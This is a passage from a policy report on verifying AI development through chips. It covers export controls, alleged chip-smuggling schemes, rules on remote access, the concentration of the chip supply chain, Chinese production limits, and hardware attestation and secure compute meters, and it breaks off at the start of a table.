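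In one respect, chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment, because some steps in their production depend on a single company. By contrast, each type of equipment covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which states coordinate their nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

AI chips differ from uranium in other ways that matter for verification. Weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses, so an undeclared stock is suspicious in itself. AI chips have many civilian uses, from drug research to recommending videos, and thousands of companies have good reason to own them. Uranium is also radioactive, which helps inspectors detect it at borders and check declarations about it, while chips emit nothing that would reveal a shipment.

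Chips also lose their value much faster than uranium. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years. The compute that a dollar buys has doubled every two to two and a half years, according to research cited by Sastry and colleagues. At that rate, new chips offer four to six times as much compute per dollar after five years. A hidden stock of chips therefore soon falls behind the frontier, which helps the verifier. But old chips can still reproduce capabilities that used to require the best hardware, and a chip register has to add a new generation every year or two.

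The most important difference between chips and fissile material is that people can use chips remotely. A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs the fissile material itself, while a company in one country can train a model on chips in another and download the result. Someone who obtains a model's weights can also skip the training that needed so many chips, whereas a bomb design is of little use without the material. Sastry and colleagues consider the release of weights a significant threat to any non-proliferation system based on compute.

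They still find the nuclear record encouraging. Few states have acquired nuclear weapons, although North Korea did so partly through illegal supply networks. This shows that states can control a sought-after technology for decades, but the methods they used would only partly work for chips.

### Smuggled chips

American export controls show that excludability depends in practice on a government's willingness to withhold chips, as well as on its supplier's power to do so. The United States requires a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China, but its policy has changed several times. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026.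 None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China. If all the approved chips had shipped, Chinese buyers would have received 27 times as many as the 90-day run needs.

Smuggling is harder to measure. O'Gara and colleagues refer to evidence of large-scale diversion but don't estimate how much there is. Court cases give some idea of the scale, but they cover only the schemes investigators found, and many of the publicly known details are still allegations.

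The largest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release of March 2026, describes the indictment of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. It does not name the manufacturer. Prosecutors allege that the scheme worked as follows:

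- A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers and falsely claimed to be the end user. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025.
- The manufacturer shipped them through Taiwan to the buyer, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.
- The defendants filled the buyer's warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which looked like the real ones but did not work. They did this to deceive the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025 and later an inspector from the Commerce Department.
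- Before the government inspection, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them.

At a rough assumed price of $500,000 for a server with eight chips, $510 million would buy about 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips. That is a quarter of the number in the 90-day example, and prosecutors say these shipments took a few weeks.

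In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another defendant, Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that a third, Chang, has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

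Prosecutors have also brought several smaller cases. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* alleges a plan to send chips worth millions of dollars to China through Thailand. Constantin mentions a Californian charged in October 2026 with sending servers worth $300 million. These are also allegations, but Sun's guilty plea shows that people have evaded the controls.

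The dummy servers show a weakness in counting chips by inspection. An inspector who compares serial numbers with a list is checking only stickers, which anyone with access to the warehouse can move. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors look for signs of tampering and test whether the equipment works. A chip with a secret key would allow a stronger check. The inspector could send it a random number to sign, and a dummy without the key could not produce a valid signature.

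### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues cite *New York Times* reporting that Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months on suspicion of smuggling, and that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which names organisations subject to special licence requirements. The listing applies to future exports, and no court has found that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

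A company like this could serve Chinese customers by sending them chips or by letting them use chips in its own data centres. Sending the chips would have broken export controls, while renting out their computing power was generally allowed until November 2026. Nvidia's sales records would be the same in either case, showing only that a company in Singapore bought the chips.

### Renting chips in other countries

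Remote access means using chips in someone else's data centre, usually by renting them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warned that developers could get round verification based on chip shipments or location without smuggling, by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

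In mid-November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule to restrict remote access to advanced computing, due to take effect on publication on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a restricted company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A company is restricted if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 has a total processing performance of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

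At 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s each, 750 chips would take over ten years to perform 10^26 operations and just over a year to perform 10^25. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent a frontier training run in a single unlicensed data centre. It also covers linked data centres, which include sites with digital links that share resources or balance workloads, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This makes it harder to split a training run between sites. However, a company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the threshold at each. Those chips would be of little use for training one large model, but they could work well for separate experiments or for answering users' queries.

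The rule also applies to chips that have already been exported. If a foreign data centre starts to provide this kind of access on covered chips it already owns, it may need permission for the new use. Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

Compliance depends on data centres knowing their customers. Suppliers must find out whether a data centre checks who owns and controls its customers, and must treat a refusal to say as a warning sign. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that banks have similar duties to prevent money laundering. These checks can catch a company that rents chips under its own name or through a known subsidiary, but are less likely to catch one that sets up an apparently independent firm abroad. They also rely on the data centre to look carefully at customers it earns money from.

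The rule's legal basis is also open to question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. A court might agree that BIS needs new legislation. Congress could settle the matter, and in December 2026 it was close to adopting restrictions on remote access in the annual defence bill, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland.

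### What a sale does not reveal

Export controls act mainly at the point of sale, when the supplier knows the buyer and can still refuse. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the buyer can later resell the chips, move them or add them to a larger cluster. Nvidia sells partly through server manufacturers and a few large distributors, and the distributors supply many more small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server manufacturers are generally liable for a reseller's actions only if they know it intends to divert the chips, although they may not deliberately ignore warning signs. Foreign resellers must also follow American law, but investigators may need another government's help to see their records.

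Avellar and Grunewald separate three things that a verifier may need to establish after a sale:

- **Location:** whether the chips are still in an authorised place.
- **User:** who owns them or rents time on them.
- **Use:** what they are computing, and whether the rules allow it.

The dummy servers in the Super Micro case hid the location of the real ones. Renting through a front company hides the user, and an authorised company that secretly trained a model above an agreed limit would hide the use. Detecting each kind of deception requires different evidence. A company in China may still be using a chip proven to be in Malaysia, and a correct count of the chip's operations does not reveal who ordered them.

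Hardware-enabled mechanisms could help most with verifying where chips are and how they are used, since the chip can supply evidence of both. Identifying the user will probably still depend on company records and customer checks, because a chip cannot detect who ultimately owns the firm that sends it work. Legislators have focused on location so far, and the defence bill was also expected to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips.

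Better evidence about chips after their sale could also reduce the need to withhold them. O'Gara and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the United States might extend its controls to third countries if it feared smuggling through them, and that reliable location checks could allow sales there to continue. The November 2026 rule extended controls to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. It introduced licence requirements for advanced chips sent to these countries, but exempted companies headquartered in the United States if they report on their chips. A company in Malaysia that could prove where its chips were would have a reasonable case for similar treatment. O'Gara and colleagues are more cautious about adversaries. They think a government might need extremely high confidence in its monitoring before it lifted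 existing controls, and would probably want to keep other safeguards even then.

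## Who makes AI chips, and how few there are

AI chips are hard to track once they are sold, but every leading chip passes through a small number of companies before then. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia for design, TSMC (the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) for fabrication and ASML, a Dutch firm, for manufacturing equipment. If these companies and a few others agreed to support a verification mechanism, nearly every new AI chip made outside China could include it. How much this helps a verifier depends on which step of production the verifier relies on and how many chips China can make without these companies.

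### From design to server

*How AI Chips Are Made*, an introduction from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides production into design, fabrication and packaging. Manufacturers then build the packaged chips into servers. Several million of Nvidia's H100 chips, for example, have gone through these steps.

Nvidia designs the H100's circuits but has no chip factory. Its market share depends on what is counted. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023* cites an estimate by the research firm TechInsights that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million of the 3.85 million data-centre GPUs shipped in 2023, or 98 per cent. This excludes AI chips that are not GPUs, such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Epoch AI includes those and estimates that Nvidia accounts for about half of the AI chips sold and over 66 per cent of the AI computing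 capacity in use. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts Nvidia's share of capacity slightly lower, at over 60 per cent, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest.

Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC, which builds up the circuits layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto light-sensitive material on the wafer, and TSMC then etches the silicon or adds material along the pattern. Shorter wavelengths of light can print finer lines. The most advanced factories use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, at 13.5 nanometres, for the finest layers. ASML makes all the world's EUV machines. Both ASML and Nikon of Japan make the older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which use light at 193 nanometres.

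TSMC's position in fabrication is almost as strong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, puts its market share at around 90 per cent for the most advanced logic chips, meaning processors as opposed to memory. Most AI chips use versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. (The "five nanometres" is the name of a generation of manufacturing and does not measure any part of the chip.)

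Factory capacity is more widely spread than TSMC's market share suggests. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), Taiwan had 52 per cent of the world's capacity for processes of five nanometres and below in the third quarter of 2023. South Korea had 18 per cent, the United States 15 per cent and China none. Samsung and Intel own much of the capacity outside Taiwan but make few of the leading AI chips. A designer that wanted to avoid a rule binding only TSMC could therefore switch to another manufacturer, although moving a design to another company's process takes much time and money.

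The processor also needs a constant supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, and an H100 has room for six stacks. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's HBM. Memory has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares* estimates that it accounted for 63 per cent of component costs in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 13 per cent for the processor.

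TSMC then joins the processor and the memory in a single package, using a method called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). According to Epoch AI, this places the parts on one base so that data can move quickly between them. CoWoS and HBM distinguish AI chips from other advanced chips much better than the fabrication process does. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of the advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that a factory cuts from its wafers. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones and personal computers. A rule covering everything TSMC makes on its advanced processes would therefore mainly affect products unrelated to large-scale AI.

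Server assembly is the least concentrated step. Epoch AI cites a 2023 estimate that servers Nvidia packaged brought in 20 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Companies such as Dell and Super Micro assembled or sold the rest. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, mostly comes in racks of 72 GPUs, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks. Large racks are easier to count than loose cards, but many more companies handle the chips at this stage than at earlier ones.

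### What a verifier gains from concentration

A rule is easier to impose when there are few manufacturers. The four largest designers are all American, so one US law could require a security feature in most of the world's new AI chips. Nvidia can also impose requirements on its customers without a new law. According to Eastland, it announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require its "neocloud" customers (smaller cloud companies specialising in AI) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track the location of processors for US government audits.

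Large companies are also well placed to resist rules. In 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. A verification scheme that depends on a few firms would need either their agreement or a government prepared to overrule them.

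The factory is also the natural place to give each chip an identity. Lithography prints the same circuits on every copy of a design, so it can put the same security block in every chip but cannot give each one a different secret key. Instead, the manufacturer can write a random number into one-time fuses while testing the chip, or the chip can derive a key from tiny accidental variations in its silicon. The manufacturer then records the matching public key beside the serial number. A verifier that received this list would know about every chip before it reached a reseller, and could later check any of them by having it sign a random number. The verifier would have to trust that the manufacturer had kept no copies of the secret keys and had left no chips off the list.

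Production records offer a way to check the list. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* for 2026 estimates the year's output from wafer counts. A leading AI chip company, presumably Nvidia, has secured about 800,000 wafers for its main chip and gets about 20 chips from each, or 16 million in total. This estimate is good enough for a market forecast but too rough for verification. If the factory averaged 20 working chips per wafer but reported 19.6 and blamed defects for the difference, it could divert 320,000 chips, ten times the number needed for the 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP described earlier.

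An inspector would therefore need a record of every chip, including the rejects, and proof that the factory had destroyed the rejects. The inspector could check this record against memory deliveries. At six stacks each, 320,000 undeclared chips would need about 1.9 million stacks, which would appear in the delivery records of SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. To hide the chips, the factory would also have to conceal the memory or persuade a memory maker to falsify its books. Packaging records could provide another check, but they are less independent because TSMC does much of the packaging itself.

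*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow chip production to continue only if the parties could monitor the chips. If they could not monitor production or prevent smuggling, it suggests banning the manufacture of new AI chips. The ban would also prevent all the harmless uses of those chips, and inspectors would still have to visit factories to confirm that they made only other kinds of chips. But their job would be simpler, because any new AI chip would be a violation and nobody would have to argue about how many working chips a wafer should yield.

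### Chips that cloud companies design for themselves

Large cloud companies increasingly design their own AI chips, and Google has gone furthest. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share comes from its TPUs. Google's TPUs therefore provide nearly a fifth of that capacity worldwide. The other large cloud companies still rely mainly on Nvidia.

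A rule that applied when Nvidia sold a chip would not cover Google's TPUs. Google uses many of them for its own models and rents others to customers such as Anthropic, so an outsider often has no sale or export to examine. Google also does not publish how many it owns, so Epoch AI infers the number from estimates of what each chip costs and from the revenue of Broadcom, which handles the TPU's physical design and supplies the finished chips to Google.

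TPUs are much easier to find further up the supply chain. Broadcom orders them from TSMC, and they need the same kinds of memory and packaging as Nvidia's chips. Rules for fabrication, memory and packaging would therefore cover TPUs regardless of who owns the design.

In-house chips cause a more serious problem when the mechanism has to report on their use. If Google makes a claim about its TPUs, it has also designed the device that produces the evidence, whereas OpenAI's claims about its Nvidia chips would rely on a device designed by Nvidia. Even if Google were honest, the verifier could not treat the design as independent and would need someone else to examine the circuits and firmware. It would have to repeat that work for Amazon and every other company that built its own chips, at least if each used a different security design.

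### Huawei, SMIC and the limits on Chinese production

China is the main gap in a verification scheme based on the allied supply chain. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, fabricates them. Neither has any reason to install an American mechanism unless the Chinese government asks for it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power within the year before publication. The comparison uses the chips' rated speeds, which may not match their performance in practice. Huawei also gained its lead while official Nvidia exports to China were on hold, and Nvidia was preparing to export the H200 there when the piece was published.

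Outsiders know less about Chinese chip output than about Nvidia's. Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates for Huawei. For Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, it can start from the annual report, which gives total units produced and sold.

Chip Briefing's *Weekly* quotes press coverage of an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies had the equivalent of about 1.16 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024. The estimate includes both imported and Chinese chips, but excludes smuggled chips and computing power in other countries. It implies growth of about 2.2 times a year, slower than the 3.3 times a year that Epoch AI estimates for the world since 2022. The total is smaller than the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI alone was using at the time.

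This stock still matters for an agreement between states, despite being behind. At the speeds assumed earlier, 1.16 million H100-equivalents could carry out 36 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time, each lasting 90 days. Even if Chinese factories supplied only a small part of that capacity, a few months of their output might be enough to break a limit of 10^26 FLOP, so verification would have to include those factories.

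Two shortages limit what those factories can make. One is of advanced lithography machines. China has no access to ASML's EUV machines, so SMIC has to print its finest patterns with DUV machines, splitting a layer into several exposures that must line up almost perfectly. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce defects, so each factory produces fewer good chips. The effect shows in the Federal Reserve figures for 2023, when China had 30 per cent of the world's capacity at 28 nanometres and above and 18 per cent between 6 and 27 nanometres, but none at 5 nanometres or below. These figures may understate what SMIC can do now.

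The other shortage is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American controls effectively closed the market. At six stacks per chip, that is enough for nearly 1.2 million chips, so Chinese designers could continue for some time on stored memory. Once it runs out, they will depend on Chinese-made HBM, smuggled stacks or designs that don't use HBM. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM use rose from about 45 per cent at the start of 2024 to more than 75 per cent at the end of 2025.

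#### The Match Act

The Match Act, a bill in the US Congress, would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment by requiring American allies to stop selling it to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The United States cannot achieve much alone, because ASML is Dutch and another important supplier, Tokyo Electron, is Japanese. Eastland reports that the bill would give American officials a period to negotiate with key allies, then direct the administration to impose controls beyond American territory.

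By early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which had not yet passed. The White House had given technical advice in November without endorsing the bill. Lawmakers had also softened it. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the revised version would let them do so with American permission. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so the effect on existing Chinese factories will depend largely on how often the US government grants permission. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

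Controls on chipmaking equipment have longer-lasting effects than controls on chips, because a machine can keep making new chips after today's are obsolete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore recommends stricter limits on selling equipment than on selling chips.

#### Do controls help China's chipmakers?

Critics of export controls argue that they encourage the industry they are meant to contain. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead, and Huawei's sales then pay for better designs and factories. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *US Export Controls on AI Chips Boost Domestic Innovation in China*, written by the market-research firm IDTechEx, argues that restrictions create a need for innovation and that Chinese companies are already responding. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long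 opposed tighter controls, arguing that American companies need to compete in the Chinese market. If China built its own complete supply chain, verification rules for TSMC, ASML and Nvidia would no longer cover a large part of the world's AI chips.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, replies that China will support its own chipmakers whatever the United States does. It expects Beijing to create artificial demand for Huawei's chips, for example by keeping American AI chips out of critical infrastructure. On this view, selling more American chips would do little to hold Huawei back and would give China more computing power in the meantime. IFP recommends restricting what the Chinese factories lack, by barring all exports of DUV immersion machines and enforcing the controls on high-bandwidth memory more strictly.

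Huawei's overtaking of Nvidia in China fits both accounts, because the pause in Nvidia's exports would have raised Huawei's share even if Huawei had made no more chips than before. Nobody can observe how much Huawei would have produced without the controls, which is what we would need to know to decide between the two. The critics are probably right that a ban on chips increases demand for Chinese ones. But Huawei can't make many more chips without EUV machines and memory, and while those remain scarce, the extra orders may raise its prices more than its output. In the longer run, equipment controls also give Chinese toolmakers a reason to catch up, so the advantage of these controls over chip controls may be mostly temporary.

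Verification would still be possible if China had a separate supply chain, but China would have to take part. Advanced chip plants are few and expensive there too, and inspectors could count chips at SMIC as they could at TSMC if Beijing let them in. Each side would then be relying on chips designed by the other, and the small number of manufacturers would not solve the trust problems this raises.

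### One chip in 400,000

The fourth premise in the case for verifying AI development through chips is that AI chips are a tiny fraction of all chips. O'Gara and colleagues state that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of chip production "as of 2023". They cite a 2024 blog post by Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, *What share of all chips are high-end data center AI chips?*, but the post's estimate is for 2022.

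The calculation divides the number of high-end AI chips by the number of chips of every kind, down to the simplest components in a car or a washing machine. A share of 0.00025 per cent is 2.5 in a million, or one in 400,000. Since the industry makes roughly a trillion chips a year, it corresponds to about 2.5 million AI chips:

(2.5 × 10^6) ÷ 10^12 = 2.5 × 10^-6 = 0.00025%

The TechInsights figures provide a rough check on Heim and Pilz's figure for 2022. They show 3.85 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and Wccftech reports that Nvidia shipped almost a million fewer in 2022. That would put the 2022 total at around 2.8 million, slightly above Heim and Pilz's figure. Some difference is to be expected, because not every data-centre GPU is a high-end AI chip.

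The number has grown a great deal since then. Deloitte starts from the 16 million chips of the leading company in 2026, assumes that it has 80 per cent of the market and arrives at about 20 million AI chips in all. It puts total chip sales in 2025 at 1.05 trillion. The share is then

(2 × 10^7) ÷ (1.05 × 10^12) ≈ 1.9 × 10^-5 = 0.0019%

or one chip in about 52,500. Deloitte prints the result as 0.2 per cent, which is a hundred times too high. A share of 0.2 per cent would be 2.1 billion AI chips, or one for every four people on Earth.

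The assumed market share matters more than the exact number of wafers. Epoch AI attributes only about half of the AI chips sold to Nvidia. If Nvidia made 16 million chips, that share would put the total at about 32 million.

| Year and basis | AI chips | All chips | AI share | One in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Heim and Pilz | 2.5 million | 1 trillion | 0.00025% | 400,000 |
| 2023, TechInsights (GPUs only) | 3.85 million | 1 trillion | 0.00039% | 260,000 |
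| 2026, Deloitte's 80% market share | 20 million | 1.05 trillion | 0.0019% | 52,500 |
| 2026, Epoch AI's 50% share of units | 32 million | 1.05 trillion | 0.0030% | 33,000 |

The totals for all chips in 2022 and 2023 are rounded, and those in the last two rows are for 2025. Even so, AI chips are clearly several times more common than in 2022, probably 8 to 13 times. The percentage in the 2025 paper is out of date, but the premise it supports still holds, because a rule limited to AI chips would not affect more than 99.99 per cent of new chips, including nearly all those in phones, cars and household appliances.

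Such a rule could be expensive even if it covered few chips, because AI chips are extremely valuable. Deloitte expects them to bring in nearly $500 billion in 2026, about half of the chip industry's revenue. That is roughly $25,000 per AI chip, while the average chip of any kind sold for 74 cents in 2025. If a security mechanism added 1 per cent to the price of every AI chip, buyers would pay about $5 billion more a year. Sales are likely to keep growing, and an industry report described by I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication, projects that revenue from semiconductors in AI data centres could reach $1.2 trillion a year by 2028.

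What happens to AI chips also affects the rest of the chip industry. Memory companies have moved production towards the types that AI data centres use, and Deloitte reports that prices for common kinds of consumer memory rose about fourfold between September and November 2025. A licensing system that delayed AI chips could therefore affect laptop prices, even if no rule applied to laptops. The effect on chip factories would be smaller, because AI chips use only a modest part of their capacity.

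### Where to draw the boundary

All of these counts depend on which chips are included, and even the word "chip" is ambiguous. In late 2025 Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two. Epoch AI counts packages and gets 3 million. A rule that set a limit per chip would have to define "chip", or a designer could comply by describing one large chip as two.

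Regulators also have to define "high-end", and manufacturers design products to fall outside the definition. The first American export controls on AI chips, in October 2022, took account of both how fast a chip could compute and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes them as basically identical to the restricted models except for slower data links and, on the H800, weaker high-precision arithmetic, which matters more for scientific simulation than for training AI. Epoch AI estimates that the two chips made up about 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware until the United States banned them in October 2023.

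Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, computed much more slowly but kept plenty of fast memory, which is useful for running AI models. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. The US government stopped those sales in April 2025, and eight months later agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200. In little more than three years, the government had lowered the limit on chips sold to China twice and then raised it, the last time more for political and commercial reasons than technical ones. Controls on memory chips use another measure, data transfer speed relative to chip area.

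A verification scheme would face the same pressure, and progress in hardware would add to it. As with compute thresholds, a fixed limit would gradually cover ordinary products, while a limit that rose with the best chips would stop covering older chips that were still useful in large numbers. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip until late 2022, has about a third of the H100's peak speed, so about 100,000 of them could in principle replace the 32,000 H100s in the 90-day training run.

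Gaming cards are the hardest case, because speed alone does not separate them from data-centre chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, can perform about 330 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, slightly more than the A100's 312 trillion. But it has 24 gigabytes of memory, while the H100 has 80, and it lacks the fast direct links that let data-centre chips work as one machine. Holding the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 model would take 34 RTX 4090s, against 11 H100s. Training the model would need several times more memory, and the gaming cards would sit idle much of the time while data moved between them.

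These weaknesses make gaming cards harder to use for AI but don't prevent their use. O'Gara and colleagues report that customers have bought large numbers of them and connected them for training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service, because they were cheaper or because export controls did not cover them. They cite a 2023 report that Chinese factories took apart RTX 4090s and rebuilt them in a form better suited to AI servers. A cluster of such cards may be adequate for experiments, smaller models and inference. A frontier training run would be much harder, at least until developers find better ways to train over slow connections.

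O'Gara and colleagues suggest that Nvidia might want to detect gaming cards being used in place of data-centre chips, since it charges far more for data-centre chips. But putting a mechanism in every gaming card would extend monitoring to millions of privately owned computers, so verification would no longer leave ordinary computing alone. A rule could instead apply to anyone who assembles more than a certain amount of computing power at one site, whatever use the chips were sold for. This would spare people who play games at home, but the verifier would have to find large clusters of gaming cards through electricity use, purchase records and inspections, because the cards would contain no monitoring mechanism.

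## How a chip can report what it has computed

A register of chips can show who could train a large model, but not what anyone has trained. The chips could supply that information themselves if their owners could not falsify it. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of report, from easiest to hardest. Compute accounting gives the number of operations, workload classification gives the type of work, and detailed workload verification establishes facts about a model or its training data.

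### From a secret key to a signed report

All three kinds of report depend on attestation, which has five steps:

1. The chip generates a key pair and keeps the secret key. O'Gara and colleagues consider this safer than copying in a key made elsewhere, since somebody could keep a duplicate.
2. The manufacturer enters the public key in a register.
3. Each time the chip starts, it calculates a hash of its firmware. A hash is a short number computed from a file, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. While the chip works, its meters record usage.
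4. The verifier sends a new random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the challenge, the firmware hash and the meter readings together.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the registered key, the hash against a list of approved firmware, and the challenge against the number it sent.

Without the challenge, an owner could record signed reports while a chip did permitted work and send them again during a secret training run.

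The third step also requires a way to check the code that calculates the hash. Chip designers use a root of trust, a small component that runs first and that the owner can't alter. In a process called secure boot, the root of trust checks the next piece of firmware before letting it run, and that piece checks the one after it. An attacker who defeats the root of trust can make every later check pass.

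O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the secret key in a small, separate security module, because a simple component has fewer hidden flaws. But the module will sign whatever data reaches it, so the path from the meter to the module also needs protection.

### Meters that the owner cannot reset

AI chips already have performance counters, which record arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data transfers. Programmers use them to find out why a program is slow, and reset them before each test. A developer could therefore train a model for a month, reset the counters and have the chip sign a reading of almost zero, which would be accurate but would leave out the training.

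A secure meter would count the same things but allow a reset only in defined circumstances, such as the renewal of a licence. It would also need to keep its total when the power goes off. A counter that can only rise is called a monotonic counter, and building one that counts arithmetic operations is difficult. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it too often.

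Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and saves its total once an hour, so that each save covers about 1.4 × 10^18 operations. An owner who always cut the power after 59 minutes could keep the saved total from ever rising. O'Gara and colleagues describe two remedies. A capacitor could hold enough charge for the chip to save its latest count as the power fails, or the chip could round its total up whenever it starts. Rounding up by an hour's work would remove the benefit of cutting the power, but if an honest operator restarted its chips every day, it would overstate their work by up to 4 per cent.

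For some reports, the chip must run a program as well as count operations. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor where a program can run that the machine's operator can't read or change. A program in a TEE could read the meters, classify the workload or test a model. TEEs add encryption steps that can slow the chip down. Also, the more of the chip a monitoring program can access, the more an attacker gains by subverting it. O'Gara and colleagues think a secure meter and a signing module might be enough for counting operations.

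### What Nvidia's chips already offer

Nvidia's H100 can attest to its identity and firmware. It also supports confidential computing, the commercial name for running customers' work in a TEE, which lets cloud customers keep their data and models hidden from the cloud company. The H100 has dedicated circuits to encrypt traffic over PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the server's main processor. Large models also need NVLink, the faster connection between GPUs, and O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential computing across several GPUs would probably require encryption circuits there too. Nvidia advertises that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, protects NVLink traffic.

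The loss of speed depends on how much data crosses the encrypted connections. In a 2024 benchmark cited by O'Gara and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for most typical language-model queries on the H100's generation of chips, and almost none for large models and long texts. Nearly all the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU. These results cover inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data at every step, so the slowdown could be quite different.

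These functions let a verifier confirm that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware. Chips still lack a secure meter, so they cannot prove how much they have computed.

### Adding up the operations

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips with secure meters. The verifier collects a signed count from each chip at the start and end of a 30-day period and adds up the increases. The developer declares one training run, of a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and says the chips also processed 10 trillion tokens for users.

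| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
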